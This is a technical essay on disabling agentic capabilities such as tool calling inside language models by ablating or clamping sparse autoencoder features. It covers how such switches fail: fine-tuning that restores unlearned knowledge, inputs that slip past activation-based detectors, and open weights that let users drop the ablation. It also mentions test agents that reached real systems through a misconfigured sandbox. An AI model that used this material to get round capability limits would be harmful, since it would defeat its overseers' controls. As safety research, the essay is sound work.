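# Ablating internal features as a deployment switch for agentic capabilities

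## What a capability switch is and what would make it reliable

A capability switch is a change inside a trained AI model that makes one ability unavailable and leaves the rest of the model as it was. The agentic abilities considered here are calling software tools, writing code and persuading people. A developer might sell the same language model to a software firm and a school, but want it to write code only for the firm. The usual proposal is to find the internal features, or parts of the model, whose activity tracks the ability, and disable them while the model runs. This needs no retraining, and the developer can undo it at any time.

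A capability switch is attractive largely because it would save money. Developers can already leave a subject out of the training data, but Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* notes that this produces one model with a fixed set of abilities, and that a second version requires a second training run. A switch would give developers many versions for roughly the cost of one. Its reliability depends on what happens inside the model when someone flips it.

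### The residual stream

Today's leading language models are transformers, a type of neural network that takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information from one token's position to another's, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into a score for every possible next token.

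Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described what connects the layers. At each token there is a running vector, the residual stream. Every part of every layer reads from it and adds its own result back in. After L layers the stream is therefore a plain sum:

x_L = x_0 + (a_1 + m_1) + (a_2 + m_2) + … + (a_L + m_L)

Here x_0 is the token's starting vector, and a and m are the outputs of the attention part and the MLP in each layer.

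A switch is conceivable because the residual stream is a sum, so a researcher can subtract one contribution and let the model continue with what remains. But Elhage and colleagues point out that information stays in the stream unless a later layer deletes it, and that different layers can write to separate parts of the vector without interfering. So removing one contribution may leave much the same information elsewhere in the stream, written by another layer.

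### Features and how researchers find them

A feature is a direction in this vector space, or a unit of the network, whose activity tracks some recognisable property of the text or the task. The search for features rests on two hypotheses. Under the linear representation hypothesis, networks represent concepts as directions. Under the superposition hypothesis, a network can represent more concepts than its vectors have dimensions by using nearly perpendicular directions. If both are right, a single number in the stream will usually mix many concepts, so reading the numbers one by one won't reveal much.

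A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that researchers train to undo this mixing. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three of them on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, which was then a production model. The SAE works in two steps. An encoder takes the activations x (the numbers in the stream at that moment), applies a learned linear map and sets every negative result to zero. This gives a much longer list of feature activations, f_1(x) to f_F(x), most of which are zero for any given token. A decoder then rebuilds the original vector from the few that are active:

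x ≈ b + f_1(x)·d_1 + f_2(x)·d_2 + … + f_F(x)·d_F

Each d is one feature's direction, and b is a constant. Training minimises the squared error of this reconstruction plus a penalty on total feature activity. The penalty encourages the SAE to use few features for each vector. The language model stays frozen during training.

The largest of the three SAEs had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. To work out what a feature represents, researchers look at the texts that activate it most strongly, then raise or lower its activation and check whether the model's output changes as expected. In a plain-language summary of the work, Anthropic listed features for San Francisco, lithium, immunology and, more relevant here, function calls in programming.

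Ablation means removing a component's contribution. The simplest way to ablate an SAE feature is to set its activation to zero, which changes the residual stream from x to x − f_i(x)·d_i. A basic feature switch applies this subtraction to a chosen set of features on every token. Researchers also ablate features by replacing the activation with its average value or its value on another input.

Ablating features may be less effective than the formula implies. The SAEs of Templeton and colleagues accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so up to 35% may lie outside every feature in the dictionary. Feature ablation can't remove an ability that depends on that remainder. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, concludes that even when a feature is in the dictionary, its being inactive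 does not show that the information is missing. An SAE may split one concept across several features, or a specialised feature may represent part of what a broader one would otherwise cover.

Finding a well-labelled feature doesn't show that ablating it would remove the capability. Templeton and colleagues warn that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things. Similarly, a function-call feature could track text about function calls even if the model doesn't need that feature to make them.

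### What an agent is, and the simplest way to stop it

An AI agent is a language model inside a loop of ordinary software, often called a scaffold. *Beyond the Black Box* (Tatsat and Shater, 2026) describes the agent's work as a series of decisions in which the model either answers from what it knows or hands part of the job to an external tool, and then looks at the result.

The model only ever produces text. Anthropic's *How tool use works* lays out the cycle for Claude:

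1. The application sends the model a request, together with descriptions of the available tools.
2. The model replies with a structured request that names a tool and supplies its inputs.
3. The application runs the tool.
4. It sends the result back to the model along with the conversation so far.
5. The cycle repeats until the model stops asking for tools.

Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* gives the example of a weather lookup, in which the model writes out a tool name, get_weather, with a location (San Francisco) and a unit (celsius). The lookup doesn't run until another program reads that text and acts on it.

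The outside software can block the call, which is a far simpler switch than anything involving features. For tool use and code execution, this is hard to improve on. It doesn't depend on understanding what happens inside the model, a programmer can verify it by reading the code, and no prompt can change it as long as the model's output has no effect on which calls the software allows. A developer whose only worry is that an agent might send emails or delete files should start with this switch and may not need another.

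Whoever runs the tool controls the block, though, and that is often not the company that made the model. Anthropic runs a few tools on its own servers, including web search and a code sandbox, and can withhold those. But it says the vast majority of tool traffic goes to tools that customers define and run themselves. Even if Anthropic refused to pass along structured tool requests, a customer could write a program that extracts commands from ordinary prose.

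Some abilities have no execution step to block. If a model writes a working program and a user copies it onto a laptop, the harm or benefit comes through the text. Persuasion is the clearest case, because the message itself is the action. Software can only stop it by judging the message's content, which is much harder than declining to run a command. Filters that do this exist, but they block some acceptable messages and miss some harmful ones.

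### The case for a second barrier

Barriers outside the model also fail for mundane reasons. In September 2026, Anthropic reported in "An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents" that AI agents under test that year had got into real organisations' systems because a misconfigured environment had left them connected to the internet. The incidents are good evidence that one outer barrier is not enough, but poor evidence that an internal switch would have helped, because the agents were being tested on hacking and that capability would have been left on.

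The better argument for intervening inside the model is that the usual safeguards, such as training it to refuse certain requests and running classifiers over inputs and outputs, leave the underlying capability in place. In *No More, No Less*, Rauba, Seputis and colleagues (2026) argue that the relevant computations remain in the model's weights (the learned numbers that define it), and that some prompt, or enough repeated sampling, may still trigger them. They say activation steering, which pushes the model's internal vectors in a chosen direction, has the same weakness. They propose instead to shrink the set of computations that the model can carry out on a given request.

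If an internal switch worked, it would cover persuasion and code handed over as text, which a block on execution can't. The outer barriers would still be needed. *Policy-Masked Private Experts* (2026), which proposes a gate on parts of the model itself, requires separate authorisation for tools and for any action further downstream. A second barrier adds protection only if it tends to fail on different occasions from the first, so a switch that fails on the same prompts that defeat refusal training would add very little.

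### Capability and propensity

Refusal training targets a model's propensities, while a capability switch targets its capabilities. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) defines a capability as something a model would usually succeed at if it tried, and a propensity as a tendency in how it behaves. Its example is a model that knows how to instruct somebody to develop a bioweapon but refrains from doing so. A tester who asked this model for instructions would get none and might conclude that it lacked the knowledge, although the test had measured only its refusal.

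Measurements suggest that capability and propensity are also separate in practice. *PropensityBench* (2025) compared models' rates of unsafe choices in agentic tests with their rankings on a public leaderboard of general ability, and found little connection. Gemini 2.5 Pro, near the top of the leaderboard at the time, had one of the highest rates of unsafe choices, while Claude 4 Sonnet, also highly ranked, had a much lower rate than most of the models ranked above it. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) found that models with similar capabilities can perform differently on tasks, in predictable ways, because their propensities differ.

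Suppose a researcher ablates some features and the model goes from nearly always making tool calls to nearly never making them. The drop alone doesn't show whether the model can no longer make the calls or still can but no longer tends to. In the second case, an explicit instruction or a worked example may bring the calls back.

### Four requirements

A developer who means to rely on a switch needs it to meet four conditions:

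1. The capability is gone under strong elicitation, that is, when someone makes a deliberate effort to get the best performance the model can give.
2. The model's other abilities stay.
3. The effect holds on new inputs, which nobody used in building the switch.
4. The effect survives the access that the attacker has.

Others have drawn up similar lists. Anthropic's post on its off switch names three goals: to limit access to risky capabilities as precisely as possible, to let trusted users keep them, and to preserve performance on all other tasks. Rauba and colleagues want a setting that is precise and reversible, actually restricts what the model can compute, trades safety against usefulness in a stable way, and affects some tasks more than others. These are sensible requirements for an adjustable control, but a safeguard must also be designed on the assumption that someone will try to defeat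 it, and neither list includes this.

**Strong elicitation.** A leak is any success at the blocked capability while it is switched off. One leak shows that the capability survives, but no number of failed attempts proves that it's gone. *Capability-Gated Language Models* (Vanagas, Mačijauskas and Lopata, 2026) makes this point about multiple-choice tests: a score no better than guessing describes the model's behaviour but gives little information about what remains reachable inside it. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) shows how misleading a first measurement can be. The paper applied an unlearning method, which edits a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge, to a small model trained on children's stories. On its scale, where lower scores mean more thorough removal, the forgotten topics scored 0.84 at first and 0.98 after 75 steps of further training on 128 text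 sequences per topic. The removal was weak to begin with, and this small amount of training undid almost all of it.

Better testing doesn't fully solve this. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concluded that current tests could not yet rule out a given harmful capability. A developer can reasonably claim that a switch withstood a stated amount of effort by competent people to defeat it, but should be wary of claiming more.

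**Other abilities.** Breaking a model would also stop it from writing code, so a useful switch needs low collateral damage, meaning little loss of the abilities it was supposed to leave alone. The abilities most at risk are those most closely related to the blocked one. In their tests on hazardous biology, chemistry and hacking knowledge, Vanagas and colleagues therefore checked college-level biology, chemistry and computer science separately from distant subjects such as philosophy and history, and also measured general fluency. They formally define the first two requirements as separation and retention. Anthropic concedes that some capabilities might be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly. Tool use is plausibly one of these, since it draws on following instructions, planning and writing in a fixed format, all of which a customer will want to keep.

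**New inputs.** Anyone who searches thousands of features for the set that best suppresses an ability will find some that work by luck on the examples at hand. To guard against this, Vanagas and colleagues split every test in two before they began, chose their settings on one half, and looked at the other half only once. On the unseen half, suppression was at most half as large, and for hacking questions it reversed, so the model did slightly better with the block on. Apparent gains in neighbouring subjects became losses. The study covered only one method and models of under two billion parameters, but any such search risks choosing features that worked by luck. An agent will also meet inputs less familiar than a second batch of exam questions, including other languages, unfamiliar tools and very long tasks.

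**The attacker's access.** An attacker with query access can only send inputs and read outputs. Most people who use a commercial model have this kind of access. *Policy-Masked Private Experts* assumes such an attacker, who can adapt prompts between requests and pose as a privileged user, but can't tamper with the weights, the software that runs the model or the machine it runs on. An attacker with weight access can change or retrain the weights, either directly, because the developer has published them, or through a fine-tuning service that trains the model on a customer's data.

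The first requirement is much more demanding in some of these cases than in others. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) counts a capability as concealed if a prompt, a password or a trigger can bring it back, and as erased if none of them can. By that standard some unlearning methods do erase knowledge, although the paper acknowledges that light fine-tuning can restore part of it. Erasure in this limited sense might be enough for a company that never releases its weights or lets customers fine-tune, but it would be a weak defence for one that publishes its weights.

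Published weights raise a more basic problem for ablation. If the developer's software performs the ablation as an extra step while the model runs, anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without it. The developer can instead write the change into the weights, but then has to ask how much retraining would reverse it. Vanagas and colleagues limit their claims to query access because their method does not withstand changes to the weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) states that evaluators may judge a closed model as deployed, with its safeguards running, but should judge an open one by what a well-resourced actor could extract from it through fine-tuning. Under this rule, a capability that is acceptable in a closed service can be too dangerous in a downloadable model.

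## How a feature is turned off inside the model

Turning off a feature takes a few lines of code that run at one layer whenever the model processes a token. The code reads the residual stream, computes the SAE's feature activations, changes the chosen ones and puts the altered vector back for the remaining layers to process. Choosing the right features and deciding how much to change their activations is harder than the arithmetic.

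### Choosing the features

The usual method is to compare how active each feature is on two collections of text, one about the topic to block and one of ordinary writing. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, used it to try to remove hazardous biology knowledge from two small Google models. They discarded every feature active on more than 1% of the tokens in Wikipedia articles, ranked the rest by how often they were active on texts related to bioweapons, and took the top 10, 20 or 50.

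If the ordinary text comes from Wikipedia, this rule can easily select features for biology in general, because most Wikipedia articles have nothing to do with biology. Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025) therefore compared dangerous biology with harmless biology in *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*. Similarly, a developer who wants to block code-writing should compare code with prose about software, since a comparison with novels would also select features for computing in general.

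Frequency shows only that a feature accompanies the topic. Farrell and colleagues also tried a rule based on influence. For each exam question they took the model's score for the correct answer minus its average score for the wrong ones, and called up the gradient g of this margin, which gives the change in the margin for a small move of the residual stream in any direction. Each feature's estimated influence is then

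influence_i = f_i · (g · d_i)

where f_i is the feature's activation and d_i its direction. They kept the 20 features with the highest influence, checked whether disabling each one changed the answer, and dropped those that spoiled too many unrelated questions. On the older of the two models this gave slightly fewer side effects than the frequency rule. But it fits the features to particular exam questions, which invites the kind of lucky selection that Vanagas and colleagues found on their unseen test half.

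A feature or direction can predict a behaviour very well and still have no useful influence on it. In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, Yap (2026) trained two linear predictors on the same SAE, one for a model's willingness to take risks and one for its eagerness to use tools. They explained 79.5% and 79.2% of the variance, respectively. Pushing the model along the tool-use direction at high strength made it call more tools, but pushing it along the risk direction only made it do less of everything. Candidate features therefore need to be tested by changing them, preferably alongside the control in *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), which removes an equal number of random features.

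Even if a developer ranks features by actually ablating them, the top features from one SAE may not recur when the SAE is retrained from a different random starting point. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) ranked features by how much the model's predictions worsened when each was set to zero. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the top 50 had no close match in a second SAE that differed only in its random starting point, compared with about 27 of 50 features picked at random. The cause was a single direction that accounts for most of the variance in the activations, which each SAE reconstructs with a different set of features. Training the SAE with that direction removed raised the share of top features that recurred to between 73% and 99.5% in the affected models.

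### Changing the value

Most feature interventions are cases of one formula. To force feature i to a value c, the code computes

x′ = x + (c − f_i)·d_i

Setting the feature's activation to c = 0 is called zero ablation. Setting it to the feature's average activation, c = μ_i, is called mean ablation and gives x′ = x + (μ_i − f_i)·d_i. Mean ablation is often the better choice because zero is not a neutral value for a component that is normally active. Setting the activation to a negative c is called negative clamping.

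Negative clamping, which sets a feature's activation below zero, can be a much stronger intervention than zero ablation. If a feature's activation is 10, zero ablation subtracts 10 units of its direction from the stream, while clamping it to −20 subtracts 30. Feature activations in a standard SAE are never below zero, so a negative value is one the encoder could never produce.

Two other operations need only a direction v, which may come from an SAE or from elsewhere. If v has length one, projecting it out means computing

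x′ = x − (v·x)·v

where v·x is the amount of v in the stream. After this step the stream has no component along v at all. Zero ablation doesn't achieve that, because feature directions overlap: once f_i·d_i is gone, other features may still contribute something along d_i. Projection removes their contributions too, so it is more thorough but also more likely to damage neighbouring concepts.

The other operation subtracts a steering vector:

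x′ = x − α·v

Researchers commonly find the feature's direction, v, by averaging the activations on prompts that express a behaviour and subtracting the average on prompts that suppress it. Projection removes the part of the activations that lies along v, so it has no effect when that part is zero. Steering subtracts the same vector, αv, from every token's activations whether or not the behaviour is present. The coefficient α sets the strength, and too large a value turns the output into gibberish.

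### The part the autoencoder fails to reconstruct

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, define an SAE's error as the part of the activations that it fails to rebuild:

e = x − x̂

where x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction. When the intervention code writes its result back, it could pass on the edited reconstruction and drop e. That does a lot of damage. In one of the models of Farrell and colleagues, replacing the activations with their reconstruction raised the average prediction loss on web text by 0.89, before anyone had changed a feature.

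The standard practice is to edit the reconstruction and add the reconstruction error e back. Because the decoder is a plain sum, everything except the edited feature cancels, giving x′ = x + (c − f_i)·d_i, where x is the original activation, f_i is the feature's value, c is its new value, and d_i is its decoder direction. The edit leaves e unchanged, so later layers still receive any information it contains about the blocked topic.

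There is good reason to think that e, the part of the activation x that the sparse autoencoder (SAE) fails to reconstruct, often contains structure the SAE missed. If e were random noise, nobody could predict it from x, but Engels and colleagues could predict about half of it with a linear function. The share ranged from 15% to 72% depending on the SAE and the layer. They infer that the SAE mostly fails to learn large groups of directions. Larger SAEs also had the most trouble with the same passages as smaller ones, so a bigger dictionary is at best a partial remedy.

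Reconstruction error is a particular problem for specialised subjects. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compared general-purpose SAEs with SAEs trained on clinical text, and found that the general-purpose ones left more of the linear structure of medical language in the error. This suggests that developers should train the SAE on text from the field that the switch is meant to block.

An SAE can have a high reconstruction score and still miss information that the model could use. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on Qwen-2.5-7B that explained 99.96% of the variance in its activations, but nearly all of that variance lay along one dominant direction, and the SAEs left 33% of the remaining variance unexplained. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out more generally that squared error measures distance in activation space, and doesn't directly measure whether a particular piece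 of information stays readable. An unreconstructed part that is small by this measure may still contain enough information to answer a question. In *SAE Interventions are Unreliable*, Cui, Shen and Yang (2026) restored behaviour that a clamp had suppressed, and found that it came back mainly through the unreconstructed part of the activations.

### Zeroing against clamping in the Gemma models

Farrell and colleagues ran the early test that shows most clearly how much the value a feature is set to matters. They tested gemma-2b-it and gemma-2-2b-it on biology questions from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a multiple-choice benchmark of hazardous knowledge. To exclude lucky guesses, they kept only questions that a model answered correctly in all 24 orders of the four options. For gemma-2b-it, this left 172 of 1,273 questions. The filter is good but imperfect, since the model also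 got 39 of those 172 right in every order when given only the options.

They first studied one feature, number 9163, at layer 9 of gemma-2b-it's 18 layers. It is active on text about natural selection, mutation and adaptation. They paired it with a question about antibiotic resistance in bats, to which the correct answer was A, and varied the value:

- At zero, nothing noticeable happened, and the model still gave A a probability above 0.99.
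- Down to −5 there was very little change.
- Between −10 and −15 the probability of A began to fall and that of C rose.
- At about −18 to −20 the model gave C a probability above 0.99.

Scores on unrelated exam subjects did not drop until the clamp passed −30, so there was a range in which clamping a single feature changed the answer with almost no effect on those scores.

For a capability switch, the failure at zero matters more than the success at −20. Most people would take turning a feature off to mean removing its contribution, which is what setting it to zero does. This had no noticeable effect, so the model evidently didn't need that contribution to answer the question. Setting the feature to −20 changed the answer, but that was a large push in the opposite direction, well outside the feature's natural range (its highest activation on the biology texts was 10.88).

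The change in the answer also casts doubt on whether the model lost the knowledge. Losing it should have made the model uncertain, but the model became just as confident in a wrong answer. However, it got 19 of the 24 orderings wrong, close to the 18 expected from guessing, which is consistent with lost knowledge. Farrell and colleagues leave open whether clamping destroys the old information or replaces it. For other questions and features, between 2 and 24 orderings flipped.

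Farrell and colleagues then clamped many features at once in gemma-2-2b-it and compared the result with Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which retrains weights in three layers so that the model's activations become scrambled on dangerous text but stay the same on ordinary text. Both methods could suppress the biology answers about equally. Feature clamping hurt performance on unrelated exam questions more, but raised the loss on general web text less. They concluded that either SAEs or the method of intervening on them would have to improve considerably before the approach could compete.

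Control experiments on two models tested whether clamping works because of what the feature means or because any large push disrupts the model. They kept the biology features as the trigger but pushed along randomly chosen feature directions. In gemma-2-2b-it, suppression became much weaker and the loss on web text rose, so the specific directions mattered. In gemma-2b-it, the random directions worked just as well. There the SAE may have been acting only as a detector of biology, with the push disrupting whatever came next. The two experiments differed in SAE, layer and selection rule as well as model, so it isn't possible to say which difference explains the conflicting results.

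Some evidence from image generators supports the disruption account. *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (2026) examined methods that multiply a concept's features by a negative number. At typical strengths, between 19% and 84% of the resulting activation values fell outside the model's normal distribution, depending on the method and model. Language models may behave differently, but the same concern applies to them. Their output may change because the model is in an abnormal state, so the change is weak evidence that the knowledge has gone.

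### Acting only when the topic appears

Conditional clamping means intervening only when the model's activations indicate that the blocked topic is present. Farrell and colleagues used a weak form of this, clamping a feature only where its activation was above zero. Khoriaty and colleagues found that activations were rarely exactly zero, which made the clamp act far too often, so they raised the threshold. In their second method, if any selected biology feature exceeds the threshold, the code leaves that feature unchanged and instead sets a different one, associated with refusal, to a large negative value. This brought accuracy on hazardous biology close to guessing but somewhat reduced general knowledge.

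*Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) goes further and edits no features. Its method, ARIA, uses the SAE only to recognise the topic. ARIA tracks how often each feature has been active so far, its highest activation, and its highest activation within the first 64 tokens. A simple classifier turns these numbers into a score. If the score is above a threshold, the system replaces the response with "I don't know." Otherwise, the model runs unchanged.

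Conditional designs have an attractive property, which Li and colleagues prove for ARIA. If the replacement never reveals anything, then

average leakage ≤ (share of blocked-topic cases the detector misses) × (worst possible leakage)

average damage ≤ (share of ordinary cases it wrongly flags) × (worst possible damage)

The proof is short because the system can leak only when the detector misses and do harm only when the detector raises a false alarm. This replaces a vague question about a model's internals with two error rates that a developer can measure. On two models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, ARIA reduced accuracy on hazardous hacking questions while keeping general knowledge within 1% of the original.

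The guarantee covers only inputs like those used to measure the error rates. An attacker will look for inputs the detector misses, and the full capability is available on those because the underlying model is unchanged. The method is therefore more like a content filter that reads activations than like disabling part of a model. It may be a good safeguard, but it doesn't provide the separate barrier that was the main reason for intervening inside the model.

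### The cost to other abilities

Intervening on a feature unconditionally can damage a model's other abilities. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) amplified a feature instead of turning one off. They found a feature in Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini that promotes refusal, number 22373, and clamped it to a high value so that the model would refuse more harmful requests. It did, but it also got worse at almost everything else.

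| Phi-3 Mini | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused | General knowledge (MMLU) | School maths problems (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 58.3% | 6.0% | 68.8% | 82.5% |
| Safety instruction in the prompt | 69.5% | 18.1% | 68.0% | 83.5% |
| Feature clamped to 10 | 90.7% | 40.6% | 58.6% | 70.0% |
| Feature clamped to 12 | 96.0% | 68.4% | 36.0% | 35.6% |

MMLU has four options per question, so 36% is not far above guessing. O'Brien and colleagues looked for refusals in the benchmark answers and found none, so refusals don't explain the low score. The SAE's imperfect reconstruction doesn't explain it either, because they added the error back. When they amplified an unrelated feature for Western philosophy, the losses were sometimes even larger. In one answer the model credited Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. Amplifying refusal in Llama 3.1 8B, a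 larger model, also cut its maths score from 78.9% to 60.7%.

These figures don't carry over directly to switching a feature off, because O'Brien and colleagues increased a feature's activation on every token, whereas zeroing an inactive feature changes nothing. But in the Gemma case, the intervention that did no harm also didn't work. If a switch has to rely on large changes to activations, its developer should expect similar harm wherever it acts, and the best hope of limiting that harm is to make the switch act rarely.

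Two studies from 2026 tested whether developers could predict the side effects. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered each of three models along directions for about 50 behaviours and scored the outputs on 67 behaviours, from concision to refusal. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs they tested were linked, so steering one behaviour typically changed 22 to 33 others. Most changes were modest, with a median of 0.20 to 0.25 points on a 1-to-4 scale.

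The angle between two steering directions explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects, so the common assumption that nearly perpendicular directions won't interfere is unreliable. Angles can't predict side effects much better than this because the angle between two directions is symmetric, while their effects on each other can differ. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Similarity to the refusal direction also didn't predict the effect on refusal, so a small overlap with a safety direction is not evidence of safety.

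Ong and colleagues had more success by estimating how steering at one layer changes later activations. From ordinary, unsteered text they learned a linear map W, which predicts the activations a few layers later, and a linear readout r_j for each behaviour j. The predicted effect on behaviour j of steering along v is r_j·(W·v). For the 10% of side effects it predicted to be largest, this method got the direction right in 68% to 78% of cases, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. It predicted the size of an effect less accurately than a baseline based only on which behaviours tend to change regardless of what is steered.

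Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, predicted the side effects of steering individual SAE features from statistics such as how close a feature's direction is to those of its neighbours and how directly it affects the output scores. These statistics beat simpler baselines in all four models, but the best predictor and the benefit varied by model. Choosing features predicted to have cleaner effects gave steadier effects and less disturbance of other features in GPT-2, only steadier effects in Pythia-70M, and only less disturbance in Llama-3.1-8B and, more weakly, Gemma-2-2B. A developer can use such forecasts to decide which features to try first and which abilities to check first. The forecasts are too unreliable to replace the checks, and the developer would have to fit them again for each new model.

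### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

A language model first processes the whole prompt, then generates its reply one token at a time. An intervention can run in either phase or both, and Yap's experiments suggest that this choice can determine whether the intervention works at all.

Yap steered Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B towards acting on its own instead of asking the user for help, and counted its tool calls, excluding questions to the user, in each of 50 scenarios. The model averaged 0.30 calls without steering, 1.16 with steering only while it read the prompt, and 2.10 with steering during both prompt reading and generation. Steering only during generation, at the same strength, gave 0.32, which is statistically indistinguishable from no steering. Steering only during generation at half the strength also had no significant effect.

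Yap's explanation is that the model decides whether to act or ask while it reads, then carries that decision forward. The architecture makes this plausible, because three out of every four layers are recurrent and compress everything so far into a running state, while only the fourth uses ordinary attention to look back at earlier tokens. Whether the same holds in a standard transformer is unknown. Yap tested only one trait this way, in one model, and 50 scenarios are too few to rule out a small effect. The trait is also a propensity rather than a capability, and a model might well need its coding or tool-calling features throughout generation.

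The safe course is to apply the switch from the first token of the prompt onward, including to each tool result that an agent reads later. Services that process a long prompt once and reuse the stored result for many customers would need a separate stored copy for each setting of the switch. A copy made with the capability enabled could already contain the model's decision to use it, and a block that starts later would not remove that decision.

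## Tool use: what suppressing internal signals achieves

A switch for tool use could act when the model decides whether to call a tool, when it picks one, or when it writes the request in a format that the surrounding software can read. Researchers have found internal signals related to each of these steps and have used some of them to make models call tools far less often. Most of these researchers wanted to save money by cutting unnecessary calls, so their tests rarely show whether a model could still call a tool if someone tried to make it.

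### What the prompt contributes

A model's knowledge of biology is in its weights, but the model usually learns about a particular tool, such as a customer's weather lookup, from a description in the prompt. Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* that tools exist only in the context the model is reading. A developer therefore can't expect to find a ready-made feature for a tool that a customer has just invented.

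Gong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, measured how much the prompt contributes to tool calls in Qwen3-8B. They divided the standard text around a request into role instructions, tool descriptions and a template showing how to write a call. Removing the template nearly eliminated calls. With the template alone, the probability of a call was close to one whether the user asked the model to write code or only to discuss it. The tool descriptions made the model more sensitive to the request. With all three parts in place, the average probability was 0.85 for a neutrally worded task and below 0.01 for a request to discuss it.

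The weights still have to supply the general skill of reading a tool's description and writing a suitable call. They also seem to hold some tendency to call tools even when none is offered. Ke, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools*, tested for calls that models wrote when the prompt offered no tool, and treated these as one kind of unnecessary call. So an internal switch has to act on the general skill. If it succeeded, it would also cover tools that nobody had thought of when the developer built it. But whoever writes the prompt would still control much of what makes the model call a tool.

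### Signals that are easy to read and hard to use

A model's need for a tool can be detected in its activations before it writes anything. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) labelled a task as needing a tool if the model failed it without one, then trained a linear classifier on the model's activations at the end of the prompt. Across six models, the classifier ranked a task that needed a tool above one that didn't 89% to 96% of the time. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) found that the model's actual decision about whether to call a tool is also easy to read, in most layers and at most token positions.

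Redundant copies of the signal make monitoring easier but are discouraging for ablation, which may remove only one of them. Ke and colleagues could predict a missed call from 1 or 2 MLP neurons and an unnecessary call from 2 to 16. However, a random set of neurons detected failures almost as well as their full selection of the same size, a few percent of all neurons. Intervening directly on the neurons that the detector relied on did no better than the controls.

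As Yap found with risk-taking, a direction that predicts a behaviour well can be poor at changing it. In Llama-3.1-70B, Chen and colleagues trained a classifier that perfectly separated the moments before the model wrote code from the moments before it reasoned in words. Steering along the classifier's direction left an average of 1.24 tool calls per maths question, compared with 1.68 for a random direction. Steering along the difference between the two cases' average activations, scaled to the same length, left only 0.24, even though this direction separated the cases less well.

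Tatsat and Shater, two researchers at Barclays, trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict from SAE features whether an agent needed a tool. Zeroing the probe's top 10 features in GPT-OSS 20B changed 4 of 10 predictions. In Gemma 3 27B, zeroing 200 features changed only 1 of 10. These results are easy to over-read because they measure only changes in the probe's output. Tatsat and Shater didn't run the agent with the features disabled, and they leave the effect on its actual tool calls to future work.

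### Steering away from a tool call

The heading experiments of Chen and colleagues did change what models did. They asked five models to write each step of their work under a heading, such as Reasoning, Code, Search or AskUser (a question to the user). Every heading opened with the same hash marks, so the model settled on its next step just after writing them. The researchers built a separate vector for each tool in four steps:

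1. GPT-4o wrote worked solutions in this format for 60 training questions, 20 from each of three subjects.
2. The model under study read the solutions, and the researchers recorded its residual stream at the hash marks of each heading.
3. Within each solution, they took the average at the Reasoning headings and subtracted the average at the tool's headings.
4. They averaged these differences over all the solutions.

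In symbols, for N solutions,

v = (1/N) · Σ (r_i − t_i)

where r_i and t_i are the average activations at the Reasoning and tool headings of solution i. The vector points away from the tool and towards reasoning in words, so adding it should suppress calls. They added it only when the model was about to name its next step, at a single layer roughly halfway through the network.

The table gives the average number of tool calls per question when they added v and when they projected it out instead.

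| Model | Maths: unchanged | Maths: v added | Maths: v projected out | Current information: unchanged | Current information: v added | Current information: v projected out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 3.90 | 0.56 | 4.82 | 1.67 | 1.12 | 2.92 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.93 | 0.35 | 2.25 | 2.05 | 1.50 | 3.87 |
| Mistral-Nemo (12B) | 2.35 | 0.52 | 2.66 | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.87 |
| Mistral-Small (24B) | 1.55 | 0.13 | 2.21 | 1.73 | 1.48 | 3.20 |
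| Llama-3.1-70B | 3.53 | 0.82 | 4.31 | 2.08 | 1.90 | 2.99 |

Adding the code vector cut calls on maths questions by 77% to 92%. Adding the search vector cut calls on questions that needed current information by a third at most, and made no real difference for Mistral-Nemo. Chen and colleagues think the models could do much of the maths without running code, but couldn't supply recent facts without searching. This is plausible, but the search vector may also simply be weaker than the code vector. The prompt for current information also let the models ask the user questions, which the search vector did not target, so some of the remaining calls may be such questions.

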